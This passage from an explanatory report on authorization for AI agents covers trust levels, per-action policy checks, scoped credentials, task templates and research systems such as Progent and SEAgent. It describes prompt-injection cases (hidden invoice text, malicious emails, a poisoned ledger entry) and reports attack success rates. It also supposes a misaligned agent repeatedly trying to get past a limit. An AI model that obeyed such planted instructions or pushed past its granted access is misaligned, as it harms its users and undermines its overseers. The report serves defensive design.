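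They are easy to mix up, however, and other uses of "trust" add to the confusion. Researchers in AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, often call a model trusted when it seems too weak to carry out serious sabotage. The three tiers in Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) grade the controls around a deployment, not the model. A policy that uses "high trust" without specifying which sense applies is likely to give somebody the wrong permissions.

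### Few levels, many levels or none

The main reason to have few levels is that the managers who approve agents, the engineers who configure them, and the auditors who check the result can all remember four levels. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* offers its levels, which run from Intern to Principal, as an alternative to either allowing an agent or blocking it. An agent at the Intern level may only observe, and it earns more autonomy as it shows it can handle more.

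*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses five levels and describes each by the human's role, from "hands on" to "mind off". It separates what an agent can do from what an organisation permits it to do, so a very capable agent may stay at a low level indefinitely. It also predicts that most real uses will stay in the lower three levels. If that is right, most of the detail in a scale with many levels would cover cases that seldom occur.

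A short ladder forces unlike permissions into one order. Compare an agent that may read every customer record but spend nothing with one that may read a single record and refund up to £50. Neither is above the other. Shajari expresses this mathematically. Authority $A$ is at most as wide as authority $B$, written $A \preceq B$, if $A$ is no more permissive than $B$ in any respect. It follows that every request $q$ that $A$ allows is also one that $B$ allows:

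$$\{q : q \models A\} \subseteq \{q : q \models B\}.$$

Neither agent passes this test against the other, so authority has only a partial order, and a ladder adds rankings that this order doesn't contain. The illustrative table has six columns with four possible settings each, but it allows only four of the $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations. In Shajari's trading example, a market crash could lead the company to cut the agent's position limits, require human approval or allow recommendations only. Those changes are in different columns, and a single step down the ladder might make all of them when one would be enough.

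Each skill can also have its own level. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess with full autonomy whether a caller is a likely customer, but can only draft contract terms. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also keeps a separate level for each skill, with automatic demotion but a human decision for every promotion. This seems a clear improvement over one level per agent, because good work on one task is weak evidence of good work on another. But a company with 50 agents that have ten skills each would have to keep 500 levels up to date, and an out-of-date level is the kind of standing permission that zero trust is supposed to remove.

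The remaining option is to have no levels and judge every action separately. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) argues for a version of this at Google. In its hypothetical example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports and tries to open a highly confidential planning document. The older BeyondCorp checks would allow the request because the agent and its user both have valid credentials. The new design also considers that this user handles only financial services clients in the US Northeast, has recently been trying to open unrelated material and has no assignment that calls for the document. The user must then confirm that the request was intended and ask the document's owners for approval. SalesGenie's own reputation hardly affects the decision, so a permanent trust level for the agent would have added little.

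This approach is the most precise and the closest in spirit to complete mediation, but its precision depends on the judge. At Google, the judge is partly an AI system that infers what the user and the agent intend, and Silverlock points out that an attacker can influence those inferences through the same text that misleads the agent. A company also can't easily promise an auditor that something will never happen if a model decides each case afresh. Valente and Zalewski accept this, and keep a floor of fixed rules beneath the AI's judgement because a fully dynamic system is hard to verify. The evidence so far is thin, as Adkins and Ramamoorthy report that early internal versions have improved the detection of access abuse but give no figures.

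Levels and separate judgements are compatible, and most organisations will probably need both. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions adjusted to the risk where the stakes are high. The sensible arrangement is to use a few levels, assigned by task, to limit what an agent can do, and to check each action within those limits. A level 2 email agent could then never send a message by itself, even if an AI judge accepted its reasons, and the separate check would still stop it from using Alice's figures in a draft reply to Bob. Levels are more useful when there are more agents. A company with three agents could write out each one's permissions by hand instead of using levels, but a company with three thousand needs some shorthand, if only so that a person can notice when an agent has more access than its job requires.

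## How can each action an agent takes be authorized separately?

BeyondCorp-style checks decide which application an employee may open. An agent that passes them might then read, delete or pay an invoice, and a company may want to allow only one of those. For agents, the enforcement point therefore has to check each action as well as access to each application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly explains that the policy engine can stop an agent from moving funds even if the agent was allowed to read the data behind the payment.

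Agents act through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with specific arguments, such as a payment function with an amount and an account number.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose Priya, an accountant, asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from Harlow Print, a supplier already on file. The steps in this invented example follow Silverlock's Agent Access Model from August 2026.

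1. Priya's request starts a task. The policy engine finds the template for paying an invoice and sets the limits: read the invoice folder, make one payment of up to £5,000 to a supplier on file, and finish within ten minutes.
2. An identity service issues a task-scoped credential, which is proof of identity and permission that is valid for one task and expires with it. The harness keeps the credential.
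3. The model reads the invoice and proposes a call that would pay Harlow Print £1,800.
4. The harness turns the proposal into a complete request, including the account number, and freezes it so that nothing can change afterwards.
5. The policy engine compares the frozen request with the task's limits and allows or refuses it.
6. If the engine allows it, the harness sends that same request to the payment service with the credential.
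7. The harness and the policy engine log the request, the decision and the outcome.

If the invoice contains hidden text with new bank details, the model may well propose paying the wrong account in step 3. The engine then refuses the payment in step 5 because that account isn't on file, so the attacker gets no money.

Freezing the request prevents its details from changing between the decision and the action. Suppose the harness asked the engine to approve "a payment to Harlow Print" and looked up the account number only after approval. Anyone who changed the supplier's record in between could redirect the money, and the log would still show an approved payment.

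The harness can also give the engine a wrong description of the action. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, a policy system Shaw built. Oathpost can enforce one policy in four places: inside the agent's own code, in a gateway in front of a tool server, in a network proxy, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. When two of these enforcement points could handle the same test case, they nearly always gave the same decision for the same reasons.

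The exception was a defect in the hook; the policy and the policy engine were both correct. The hook could not process very large whole numbers, so when a call contained one, it did not consult the engine and, under the default setting, let the call through.

Shaw also deliberately made the enforcement points drop arguments from requests. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same because the dropped argument did not matter under that policy. Only comparing the recorded request with the original revealed the fault. A company that tests its harness by checking only the allow and deny decisions would miss such a fault until a dropped argument changed a decision.

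### Making the decision and recording it

Fairly simple code can decide whether to authorize an action. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a specification called the Open Agent Passport, in which an engine checks each request. It checks that the agent's "passport" is active and covers this kind of action, that a policy for the action exists, and that the request breaks none of the policy's rules, such as a maximum amount. If any check fails, the engine refuses the request. No model takes part, so the same request always gets the same answer.

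A decision took a median of 53 milliseconds in Uchibeke's measurements, and between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds in Shaw's, depending on where the check took place. Even at 91.8 milliseconds per decision, an agent that makes 200 calls would wait about 18 seconds in total, which is a short delay for most tasks.

Uchibeke's company also invited people to attack its system for a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attackers persuaded the model in 74.6% of attempts. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. This supports the idea that persuading the model doesn't help if fixed code has final control over which actions run. However, the company was testing its own product, and the test didn't measure how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would have blocked. Uchibeke acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against harmful side effects of permitted actions, or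 against an attacker who takes over the software that calls the engine.

The last step is to log what the agent did. Silverlock recommends that log entries come from the harness, the policy engine and the network, because an attacker who can influence what a model does can also influence how it describes what it did. The log should also distinguish reading from changing, since an agent that modified 10,000 records poses a very different problem from one that only read them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a similar log for the company's hosted agents, which holds every model call, tool call and result and which the system can only add to.

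If the system answers before it has saved the log entry, a crash can erase the record of an action it allowed. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund. The engine allows it, but a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries, so nobody can find out who authorized the refund. The log is tamper-evident, meaning that each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, but it still passes inspection because the remaining entries match.

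Shaw's system avoids this by storing the record before it answers, and refusing to answer if it can't. Across 70 runs with deliberately caused failures and about 156,000 requests, the log contained every decision that reached an agent. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk, crashes lost seven decisions. The drawback is that the system could make only about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation, although that was on a laptop.

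Cloudflare made the opposite choice for WriteGuard, the layer that controls its employees' agents. WriteGuard writes its log in the background so that agents don't have to wait (Roe-Meschke and Johnson, *WriteGuard*). That seems reasonable for comments on a bug report, but a company should probably accept the delay for payments.

Even with a complete log of decisions, an auditor still needs a record of each action's outcome. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them, so an "allow" in the log did not always mean that the action took place.

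### Why the model should never hold the credential

In the payment example, the harness attaches the credential after the decision, and the model never sees it. If the credential were in the model's input, hidden instructions could get the model to repeat it in an email or a web request. The credential might also end up in a log that many people can read.

A more basic reason is that an agent with the credential doesn't need the harness. Many agents can write and run programs, so an agent that has the credential could use a program to contact the payment service directly. The service would accept the request because the credential is valid, even though the policy engine never checked the payment.

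A token is a piece of data that a program presents to prove it has permission, and someone who steals one can do a lot of damage. In August 2025, CyberScoop reported that thieves had used tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent for sales, to take data from Salesforce customers over about ten days. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

One remedy is to limit what each token can do. Anthropic considers this insufficient by itself, because it assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. So Anthropic keeps tokens out of reach of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model's code runs. Tokens for outside tools stay in a vault, and a proxy handles the calls. For code repositories, the setup software configures the connection in advance, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling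 the token.

Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents, uses separate containers for the same purpose. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and processes. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes how each conversation gets its own agent, which serves one user and one task. The agent runs in one container and each tool server in another, and the platform puts each secret only where it is needed. A payment key, for example, would be in the payment tool's container. The agent also gets its own network identity when it starts. The platform deletes that identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes.

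This protects the key, but not necessarily the money, because the agent can still use the payment tool to pay somebody. Agyn also keeps an agent's files between sessions, so a hidden instruction in a saved file could outlast the identity of the agent that saved it. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four rivals but report no attacks on it, and hard spending caps are planned but not yet built.

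### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

A credential should also show the payment service which agent is making the request and for which user, but many don't. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes common setups in which an agent logs in with a fixed name and secret, and its calls to other agents and tools carry no information about the user. The payment service then can't apply Priya's limits, because the call doesn't identify her.

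Letting the agent use Priya's own login creates the opposite problem. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer called Joe, whose agents close thousands of bug tickets in an afternoon because one agent's instructions are too broad. Joe has also been closing tickets by hand, and the system records everything under his name. As a result, it takes half an hour to find the agent at fault, and afterwards nobody can easily tell which tickets to reopen.

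*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) is a standard that can solve both problems. OAuth is a widely used system for giving a program limited access to somebody's account. The harness hands in Priya's token and asks for a new one, which can be valid only for the payment service and have fewer permissions and a shorter life. The standard allows for impersonation, in which the service can't distinguish the agent from Priya, and delegation, in which the new token names both and shows that the agent is acting for her. With delegation, Joe's company could have found the agent's tickets with a search.

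The standard is weaker when one agent calls another. The token can list every agent that handled the request, but the standard lets the service consider only the user and the latest agent when deciding on access. An investigator can use the earlier names to reconstruct the chain, but a service that follows the standard can't refuse a payment because the request came through an agent that reads strangers' email. Cancelling the original token generally doesn't cancel the tokens that came from it, which is a good reason to let them expire quickly.

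Anybody who has an ordinary token can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie a token to a private key. The program must sign a new proof with that key for every request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

The proof covers the type of request and the web address it goes to, but not the content. The same proof would be valid for a payment of £1,800 or £18,000 to the same address, so the harness still has to ensure that the request it sends is the one the engine approved. An attacker who can run code in the program that holds the key can also generate new proofs, so an agent's key belongs in the harness, not in the sandbox.

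Neither standard has a concept of a task, so the company's own software has to request tokens that match the task's limits. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a protocol specifically for agents, but in September it was still one person's draft. Silverlock's design would work with any protocol whose credentials are short-lived, name the agent and the task, and can't be used if stolen.

### Cloudflare's model leaves less to decide

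The main idea of the Agent Access Model is to make an agent's permissions so small that few difficult decisions remain. When a task starts, the policy engine works out a permission ceiling $C$, which is the most that the task can ever do:

$$C = T \cap U \cap S \cap O$$

Here $T$ is what the task template allows, $U$ is what the user may do, $S$ is what the agent service may do, and $O$ is what the owners of the data and systems allow. The symbol $\cap$ means an action must be in all four sets, so each party can remove permissions but none can add them.

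For example, a template for reviewing accounts might allow an agent to read three ledgers. If Priya may open only two of them, and the owner of one of those two bars agents at the end of the month, the agent can read only one during that time. A person has to authorize a new task for it to read more. The ceiling can also shrink while a task is running, under a rule that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet.

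Checking $U$ stops an employee from using the agent's wider access, but it doesn't stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to do something the employee is allowed to do. Checking $T$ covers that case too. For example, a template for summarising invoices doesn't include payments, so the engine would block any payment.

A company can remove still more decisions by designing narrow tools. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers each night and posts the result in the finance team's chat. Its posting tool accepts only the reference number of a stored result. The channel is fixed, and the result consists of a status and some totals, with no free text. Because the agent can't write its own message or choose who receives it, the engine doesn't have to judge either.

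The model enforces the ceiling in both the harness and the network. The harness receives each tool call and its arguments, so it can distinguish reading from changing. But it can check only the calls that go through it. If the agent runs a program that opens its own internet connection, the network has to block that connection. The network can usually identify where traffic is going but not what an encrypted message contains, so it can't replace the harness.

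In Silverlock, a fault in one component is meant to leave the other working. The two can't be fully independent because they rely on the same policy and task information. If that shared part fails, both have to refuse everything.

In Shaw's tests, the network proxy could check 831 of the 859 cases about destinations, while the gateway in front of the tool server could check only 3, mostly because of how Shaw had configured the test. When a call reached the policy engine without a destination, the engine treated the destination rule as not applicable and allowed the call. A company that enforced its list of permitted sites at such a gateway could therefore get no protection from the list.

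The Agent Access Model is a reference design, and Silverlock gives no measurements of how well it works. Cloudflare's own practice differs from it. Roe-Meschke and Johnson report that the company's internal agents have the permissions of the employee they work for, and that WriteGuard can block particular tools, such as the one that merges code. This is roughly $U \cap O$ without $T$. They preferred this to separate accounts for agents, which would have created a second set of permissions to manage. But Joe was allowed to close tickets, so a template that named the relevant tickets would have stopped the agent that closed thousands of them, while nothing in $U$ would have.

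### Google's model tries to decide better

Google's Beyond Zero, from May 2026, also checks each action, but its judgement is much more involved. Fixed rules form a floor that applies to every request. Above them is a reasoning engine, a group of AI systems that considers who is asking, what they normally work on, what else they have done recently and how sensitive the data is. Valente and Zalewski call this upper layer the "ceiling", which is unrelated to Silverlock's permission ceiling.

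Most of the analysis happens in advance, because an AI system that analyzed every request in depth would be too slow. AI systems use staff and project records to determine each person's assignments, and they classify documents by sensitivity. When a request arrives, the authorization engine mostly looks up these results. A slower analysis looks for patterns across many actions, such as a person opening 500% more files than their peers.

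Besides allowing or refusing a request, the engine can issue a challenge. The challenge might require the user to explain why they need a file, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk seems serious, the engine can impose a containment, which removes some or all of the user's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others last until the security team interviews the user.

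The confirmation and the owners' approval that SalesGenie's user needed for the planning document are both challenges. If the user fails them, the slower analysis examines a longer record. It might find that the user has been trying to copy data out of the company, and then contain the user. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make most such decisions itself and pass only a tiny share to people.

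A fixed rule triggered the challenges. It requires anyone who opens a Highly Confidential document to have a work assignment that calls for it. AI helped establish how sensitive the document is and what the user is working on, which are the facts the rule depends on.

### What if the reasoning engine is wrong?

Commenters on the forum Hacker News were largely sceptical of Valente and Zalewski's paper. One wrote that "non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea", meaning that an AI system might allow a request today and refuse the same request tomorrow. Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, likes the paper's goals but calls it "aspirational", since Google uses the system it describes only internally and hasn't built all of it.

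Valente and Zalewski write of authorizing tens of millions of actions a second, and errors are certain at that scale. If the engine checked ten million actions a second and got one in a million wrong, it would make ten mistakes every second.

The reply is that the fixed rules still bind. Let $F$ be the requests that the fixed rules allow and $M$ the requests that the reasoning engine approves. The system allows only requests that are in both, and

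$$F \cap M \subseteq F$$

whatever $M$ contains. An attacker who completely fools the engine gets no more than the fixed rules would have given without it. An engine that wrongly refuses requests costs people time, but doesn't expose any data. This is a good answer to the commenter, as long as three conditions hold.

The engine must only add restrictions. Valente and Zalewski imagine that a mature system could skip the security key when a request looks routine, but then a mistake by the engine would remove an existing protection.

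Fixed rules also depend on correct facts. If an AI system had classified the planning document as ordinary, the rule about Highly Confidential documents would not have applied to SalesGenie. An unbreakable rule is of little use if a model's classification determines when it applies, so people should classify the most sensitive data themselves, or at least check the model's classifications.

Finally, the company has to keep the fixed rules strict. A manager who believes that the engine will catch any misuse may give agents broad permissions, making $F$ so large that it offers little protection.

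The Agent Access Model would probably have handled SalesGenie more simply. A template for reading sales reports doesn't include a planning document, so the engine would deny access without checking the user's clients or recent behaviour. But a user with a good reason to see the document would be worse off, because Cloudflare's system requires a new task, while Google's lets the user ask the owners for approval.

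Google's approach is better than Cloudflare's at catching misuse within the permitted limits. Suppose the template allows SalesGenie to read every sales report, but the user needs only three of them and the agent reads 4,000. Every request is within the limits, so Cloudflare's engine would allow them all unless someone had set a maximum number. Google's might detect the unusual number and prompt the user about it.

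Silverlock rightly considers the two approaches compatible. A company that has the resources for only one should start with the smaller permissions, because it can test them before the agent runs and doesn't need the kind of detailed knowledge Google has of what every employee is working on. The reasoning engine is more useful for broad tasks, where nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need. Even there, the engine is safest if it can refuse a request or require more evidence but can never grant anything the fixed rules forbid.

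## Who decides how little access a task needs?

Priya's agent could not pay a fraudster because its template allowed payments only to suppliers on file. Somebody had to write that template before Priya asked for anything. Writing a template in advance is manageable for invoices, which a company pays in much the same way every month. It is much harder for a request like "sort out the problem with the Harlow account", which might take one email or need access to six systems.

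The developer of ordinary software decides in advance how little access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has only a request in plain language, such as "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). Somebody has to work out from that sentence that the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may not touch anything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs permission only to read it.

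Sometimes nobody can know at the start what a task will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent now needs to read the inbox and send messages. One email in the inbox contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to a stranger, so the attack and the real need for more access both reach the agent as email text.

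Even when the task is perfectly clear, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Let $T$ be the operations a task needs and $A(F)$ everything that a grant $F$ allows. The grant is sufficient if

$$T \subseteq A(F),$$

and, as in Shajari's partial order, neither of two sufficient grants is smaller if each allows something the other doesn't. For about 30% of the tasks that Xu generated from Microsoft's main tables, and 3% of those from Google's, at least two grants tied for smallest in this sense. For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and includes writing data. The other is read-only but covers 565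 operations in 27 services. A company that worries about damage should prefer the second, and one that worries about leaks may prefer the first.

### Templates from an administrator

In Silverlock's Agent Access Model, an administrator writes one template for each kind of task, and every run of that kind of task uses it. Running agents more often therefore doesn't require more templates. Someone can also read and test a template before any agent uses it.

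If the administrator makes the template too narrow, the task fails and somebody complains the same day. A template that is too broad causes no visible problem until an attacker or a misbehaving model uses the extra access. Silverlock notes that policy owners may grant too much access to avoid support tickets. A mistake in a template also affects every run that uses it.

Templates don't help much with requests that nobody foresaw. The company can refuse them or write a "general assistant" template that covers nearly everything, but that template gives the agent the kind of broad access that made the procurement agent dangerous.

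### Rules in a policy language

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, uses more detailed rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to the user's own account. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

People can write these rules by hand, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls that error-prone. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each request. The model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees anything an outsider could have written. As the agent works, the model can propose changes.

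A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions by a fixed procedure, then compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the to-do example, permission to use Slack is an expansion, while limiting messages to the user's own account is not. If the hidden instruction fools the model into proposing permission to email the stranger, the solver identifies that as an expansion too.

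Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks with hidden instructions planted in the data. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to run the agent and to write the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

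The protection in these results came mostly from the model writing sensible policies. The solver contributed little, because Shi and colleagues had Progent automatically approve every expansion of access to simulate a careless user. A policy written once and never updated still cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review would take little work, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness. The solver only compares later policies with earlier ones, so it can't detect when a vague request has led to a first policy that gives the agent too much access.

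Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions. If a user asks for a hotel booking and an attacker's text steers the agent to a particular hotel, the booking is still a permitted action. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of the AgentDojo test.

### Can users write their own rules?

A user knows the purpose of a request better than an administrator does, so it seems reasonable to let users set the rules. Yan (2026) tried this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages.

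One group approved or refused every action. Another reviewed only the actions that a model had picked out. The third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with about 60% in the group that judged every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unnecessary action without stopping any required work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

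The rules were coarse, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk, so people might take more care with their own accounts. Yan also recruited part of the rule-setting group later, outside the random assignment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. Still, a company shouldn't expect users to write good rules just because the form is simple.

### A company's written policy and a model's guess

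A company could instead derive permissions from the written policy it already has, or have a model predict what each task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested both in September. An agent in this design gets a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The user's department may have the permission.
- A model predicts from the request that the task needs it.
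- It does not complete a combination that the company's policy rules out, such as reading the database and emailing outsiders in a department with no reason to do both.

The experiment used 600 synthetic requests from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model given six examples, and a simple statistical method based on word counts. The score in the last row of the table counts one to three points for each unneeded permission, depending on its risk. All 15 permissions together would score 31.

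| | Word counts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unneeded permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks missing a needed permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average risk points from unneeded permissions | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security check because it grants fewer permissions that an attacker could use. But on about one task in five, the agent would fail or have to ask for more access, and an employee whose agent fails that often will probably ask for a way around the system. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be needed (a precision of at least 0.90). No version met both conditions.

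In the study's main result, department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access that agents would have with all 15 permissions, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. That supports setting access by task instead of by job. However, the measure also counts removing needed permissions as a success, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. In the combined system, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

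The rules from the written policy made no difference while the model was working, because the model never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan then removed the model to test the rules as a backup. The rules reduced three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The worst case came from a rule against combining uploaded files with web requests. Every department was allowed to read uploaded files, so the rule removed web access from Data and Analytics even when a task involved no uploaded file. This blocked 28 of the department's 90 tasks. The policy was reasonable, but the system applied it too broadly. Noyan suggests blocking a web request only when the agent has already read an uploaded file, but has not tested this.

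When permissions come from a written policy, the person who turns the policy into rules can also misread it. Noyan wrote the three rules by hand and did not measure how closely they matched the policy. A language model used the same policy document to produce the answers that the dataset treats as correct, so agreement between the rules and those answers is weak evidence that either reading would suit a real company.

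All 600 requests were legitimate, so the study could not measure how often attacks succeed. Noyan expects the model to grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, but the study did not measure running costs or response times. The model was trained and tested on the same six departments, so its performance on other departments is unknown.

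Larger models also make mistakes with permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Coding agents often leave out necessary permissions and include unnecessary ones, according to research cited in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026).

Models may do better when ordinary software first lists the grants that are sufficient for a task. In 99% of decisions, the six frontier models in Xu's study chose a grant from such a list that could not be made any smaller. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. It would be sensible for software to list the options, a model to choose one and a person to set the outer limit.

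### Blocking dangerous routes instead

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that limits agents' access without predicting what each task needs. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever an agent decides. Each tool has labels for properties such as whether its output may contain an outsider's text and how much harm the tool could do. SEAgent tracks information as it passes from tool to tool and blocks certain routes. For example, one of its four rules stops an agent from making a sensitive change after it has read unfiltered outside material.

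SEAgent's rules are the same for every task, so a vague request can't loosen them. But the person who labels the tools can loosen them, because a dangerous tool labeled harmless will get past every rule that depends on that label. In the tests, OpenAI's o1 model proposed the labels and people checked them. SEAgent also allows anything no rule forbids, which is the reverse of the fail-safe defaults Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

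On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart. SEAgent stopped every attack, both on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. This included attacks through poisoned reference documents, which succeeded against the unprotected agent 50% to 80% of the time.

Ji and colleagues measured legitimate work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. Each cell below gives three results, for tasks with one tool, two tools, and three or more.

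| | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls | 70%, 79%, 63% | 54%, 37%, 37% | 75%, 71%, 68% |
| Legitimate tasks flagged as attacks | Not applicable | 5%, 18%, 6% | 0%, 0%, 5% |
| Seconds per task | 11, 10, 16 | 22, 34, 64 | 9, 11, 13 |

This is a good result for SEAgent, but the table leaves out its memory component, which carries information from one exchange to the next. In a separate version of the test with memory switched on, average correctness was 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. Tasks with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used about 35% more tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

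Both false refusals happened after an agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say a company could prevent these refusals by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let through instructions planted there by an attacker.

It isn't clear how much useful work SEAgent would allow in the setting where it stopped every attack, because the attacks and most of the legitimate tasks in the tests came from different benchmarks. A test with several agents measured performance but did not apply the labels or rules. For the confused deputy problem, Ji and colleagues offer only a case study, in which SEAgent stops a malicious search agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open the front door. They also assume that agents exceed their task only when an outsider leads them to, so the results don't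 show whether SEAgent would stop an agent that does so by mistake or because it is misaligned.

### Revising permissions from evidence

Whoever sets the permissions will get some of them wrong, so a company needs a way to correct them. Silverlock's design includes a Grant Review Loop, which compares each template with the logs of the runs that used it. If a permission has gone unused across many successful runs, the loop proposes removing it. If the same denial keeps occurring alongside failed work, the loop may propose adding the denied permission. A policy owner decides whether to approve each change, and approved changes apply only to later tasks.

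Removal needs a person's judgement because an unused permission may be there for emergencies. Suppose one run in 100 needs to reverse a duplicate payment. The chance that 300 runs in a row never use that permission is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so about one such permission in 20 would look useless after 300 runs. If the company removed it, the next duplicate payment would stay uncorrected until somebody stepped in.

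Adding a permission is riskier, because repeated denials can come from either a legitimate need or an attack. Suppose Silverlock's nightly reconciliation agent reads a report from the payment processor, and the processor moves the report to a new address. The policy engine refuses the agent access to that address, and the reconciliation fails every night until somebody changes the template. Or suppose an attacker has put text in a ledger entry telling the agent to send the account history to an outside support desk. The agent reads the entry every night and tries to send the history, and the policy engine refuses. After a month, the log shows 30 identical denials in either case.

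A rule that granted whatever an agent had requested 30 times would fix the first problem, but it would also give the account history to the attacker in the second case. The 30 denials in that case all come from one sentence in one ledger, so they aren't 30 separate pieces of evidence. A misaligned agent that kept trying to get past a limit could produce the same pattern without any attacker.

It helps to check whether the work failed without the extra access. In the second case, the reconciliation succeeds every night, so the agent evidently doesn't need that access. But an attacker could also write text that makes the agent stop work until its request is granted, so Silverlock also requires the task's definition and the owner of the data or system to support the request. Fetching the processor's report is part of reconciling the accounts, and the owner can confirm the new address. Repeated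 requests from the agent don't make sending the account history to a support desk part of the task.

When policy changes apply only to later tasks, an agent also can't gain access during a run by asking repeatedly, and the policy owner has time to look into the denials.

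## What should an agent lose after reading secret or untrusted data?

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding any of its permissions. Suppose an assistant may read its user's private mail, read messages from strangers and send email. A spammer can then send it a message with instructions to collect the private mail and forward it. The attack needs all three permissions, because without them the assistant couldn't access the private mail, read the spammer's instructions or send the mail out.

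A list of permitted actions is not enough because it doesn't record what the agent has read. Sending an email may be safe until the agent opens the payroll file, and dangerous afterwards. A company therefore needs rules that remove an agent's permissions as it reads secret or untrusted data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The simplest version of this idea is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). During one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

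- It processes material that an outsider may have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work alone. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

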